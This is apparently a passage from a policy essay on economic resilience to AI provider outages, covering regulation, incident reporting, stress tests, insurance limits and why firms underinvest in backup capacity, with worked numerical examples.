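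The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closer to requiring resilience. They cover uses such as AI safety components in electricity supply and road traffic, and call for resistance to errors and faults, which companies may achieve with backups. A 2026 amendment delayed the rules for those uses until December 2027. Financial regulators in the EU and Britain already require firms to plan for disruption, but most industries have no equivalent requirement for AI.

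Incident reports help prevent later failures, and they would be more useful if they included short outages and near misses, since serious failures are too rare to teach much by themselves. Reed and colleagues point out that a risk can arise from the combination of several companies' technology, so no single company can see it in advance. Sharing reports might help companies foresee such risks. Reed and colleagues also argue that supervising agents after the event works poorly because agents can act before anyone reviews their decisions. Limits on agents' actions help contain a failure that is already under way.

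Firms need a list of their AI-dependent services to know what is at stake. Shelby proposes sorting these dependencies by how critical they are and how the service could keep running without them. Some models can be replaced by another model, some by a slower manual process, and some have no fallback. A critical service with no fallback needs the most attention, including from the company's board.

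A company's dependence on an AI provider can become dangerous without any change to the software. A customer-service assistant, for example, is safe to lose while the company still employs enough people to answer the phones, but not if managers cut those jobs because the assistant works well. Another firm may use one provider for several tasks, none of them critical alone, and discover the danger only when it considers them together.

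A regulator can use a stress test to check whether an industry has enough backup capacity for a provider's failure. It would name a provider, assume that it stops for three days, and ask every firm which services would fail, which backup it would use and how much capacity it would need. Adding up the answers for each backup would show whether it could serve all the firms that planned to use it. The exercise takes staff time and produces a list of weak points that the regulator would have to protect from attackers.

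Insurance can pay for losses but is badly suited to failures that hit everyone at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays an average of $10 million a year, and the chance of paying more than $20 million in any year is below 1 in 500. If the failure of one shared provider causes all the losses, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer must pay $1 billion once in a hundred years. It must therefore hold far more money, charge more, or cap what it pays.

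Insurers mostly limit how much they cover for losses from a widespread failure. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of what the CrowdStrike failure cost the largest US companies. Since 2023 the Lloyd's of London market has also required cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that severely impair a country. Insurers can still encourage precautions by charging less to firms with a tested backup. But a payout doesn't restore a missing service, and it may come months after a hospital needed that service to treat patients.

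### Why firms buy too little protection

A firm compares the cost of a backup with its own expected losses, and leaves out the losses that the backup would prevent elsewhere. If the cost is *c*, the firm's own benefit *a* and the benefit to everyone else *b*, the firm buys the backup when *a* > *c*, while society gains when

*a* + *b* > *c*.

Suppose a backup would cost a port $1 million a year and reduce expected annual losses by $600,000 for the port and $900,000 for hauliers and shippers. The port rationally does without it, which leaves the economy $500,000 a year worse off. Each haulier would be willing to pay something towards the backup, but would also benefit if only the others paid.

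Customers can't easily see how resilient a supplier is. A provider that keeps a quarter of its machines idle has higher costs than a rival that keeps none, but looks the same to customers until something fails. A supplier that expects the government to rescue it has even less reason to prepare. Rules, subsidies or liability for customers' losses could each bring suppliers' investment in resilience closer to the level that is best for society. Liability works worst for the largest failures, because a bankrupt supplier can't cover its customers' losses.

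This doesn't justify every precaution. For an office that uses AI to draft letters, both *a* and *b* are small, and a mandatory second provider would waste money. Splitting the market can also raise costs permanently, because two half-sized foundries must each develop the same process, and each has fewer wafers from which to learn how to reduce defects. Small companies would find a fixed testing requirement hardest to afford, so a badly designed rule could reduce the number of suppliers.

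A weaker backup can also reduce security while it improves reliability. Suppose a hospital's main provider has a 1 percent yearly chance of a breach and its smaller backup has a 4 percent chance, independently. If both hold patients' records, the chance that at least one leaks them is

1 − 0.99 × 0.96,

or about 5 percent, five times the risk of using the main provider alone. The hospital could send the backup no records until it was needed, but staff would then have to rehearse the switch with invented patients and find out during a real outage whether it works with real ones.
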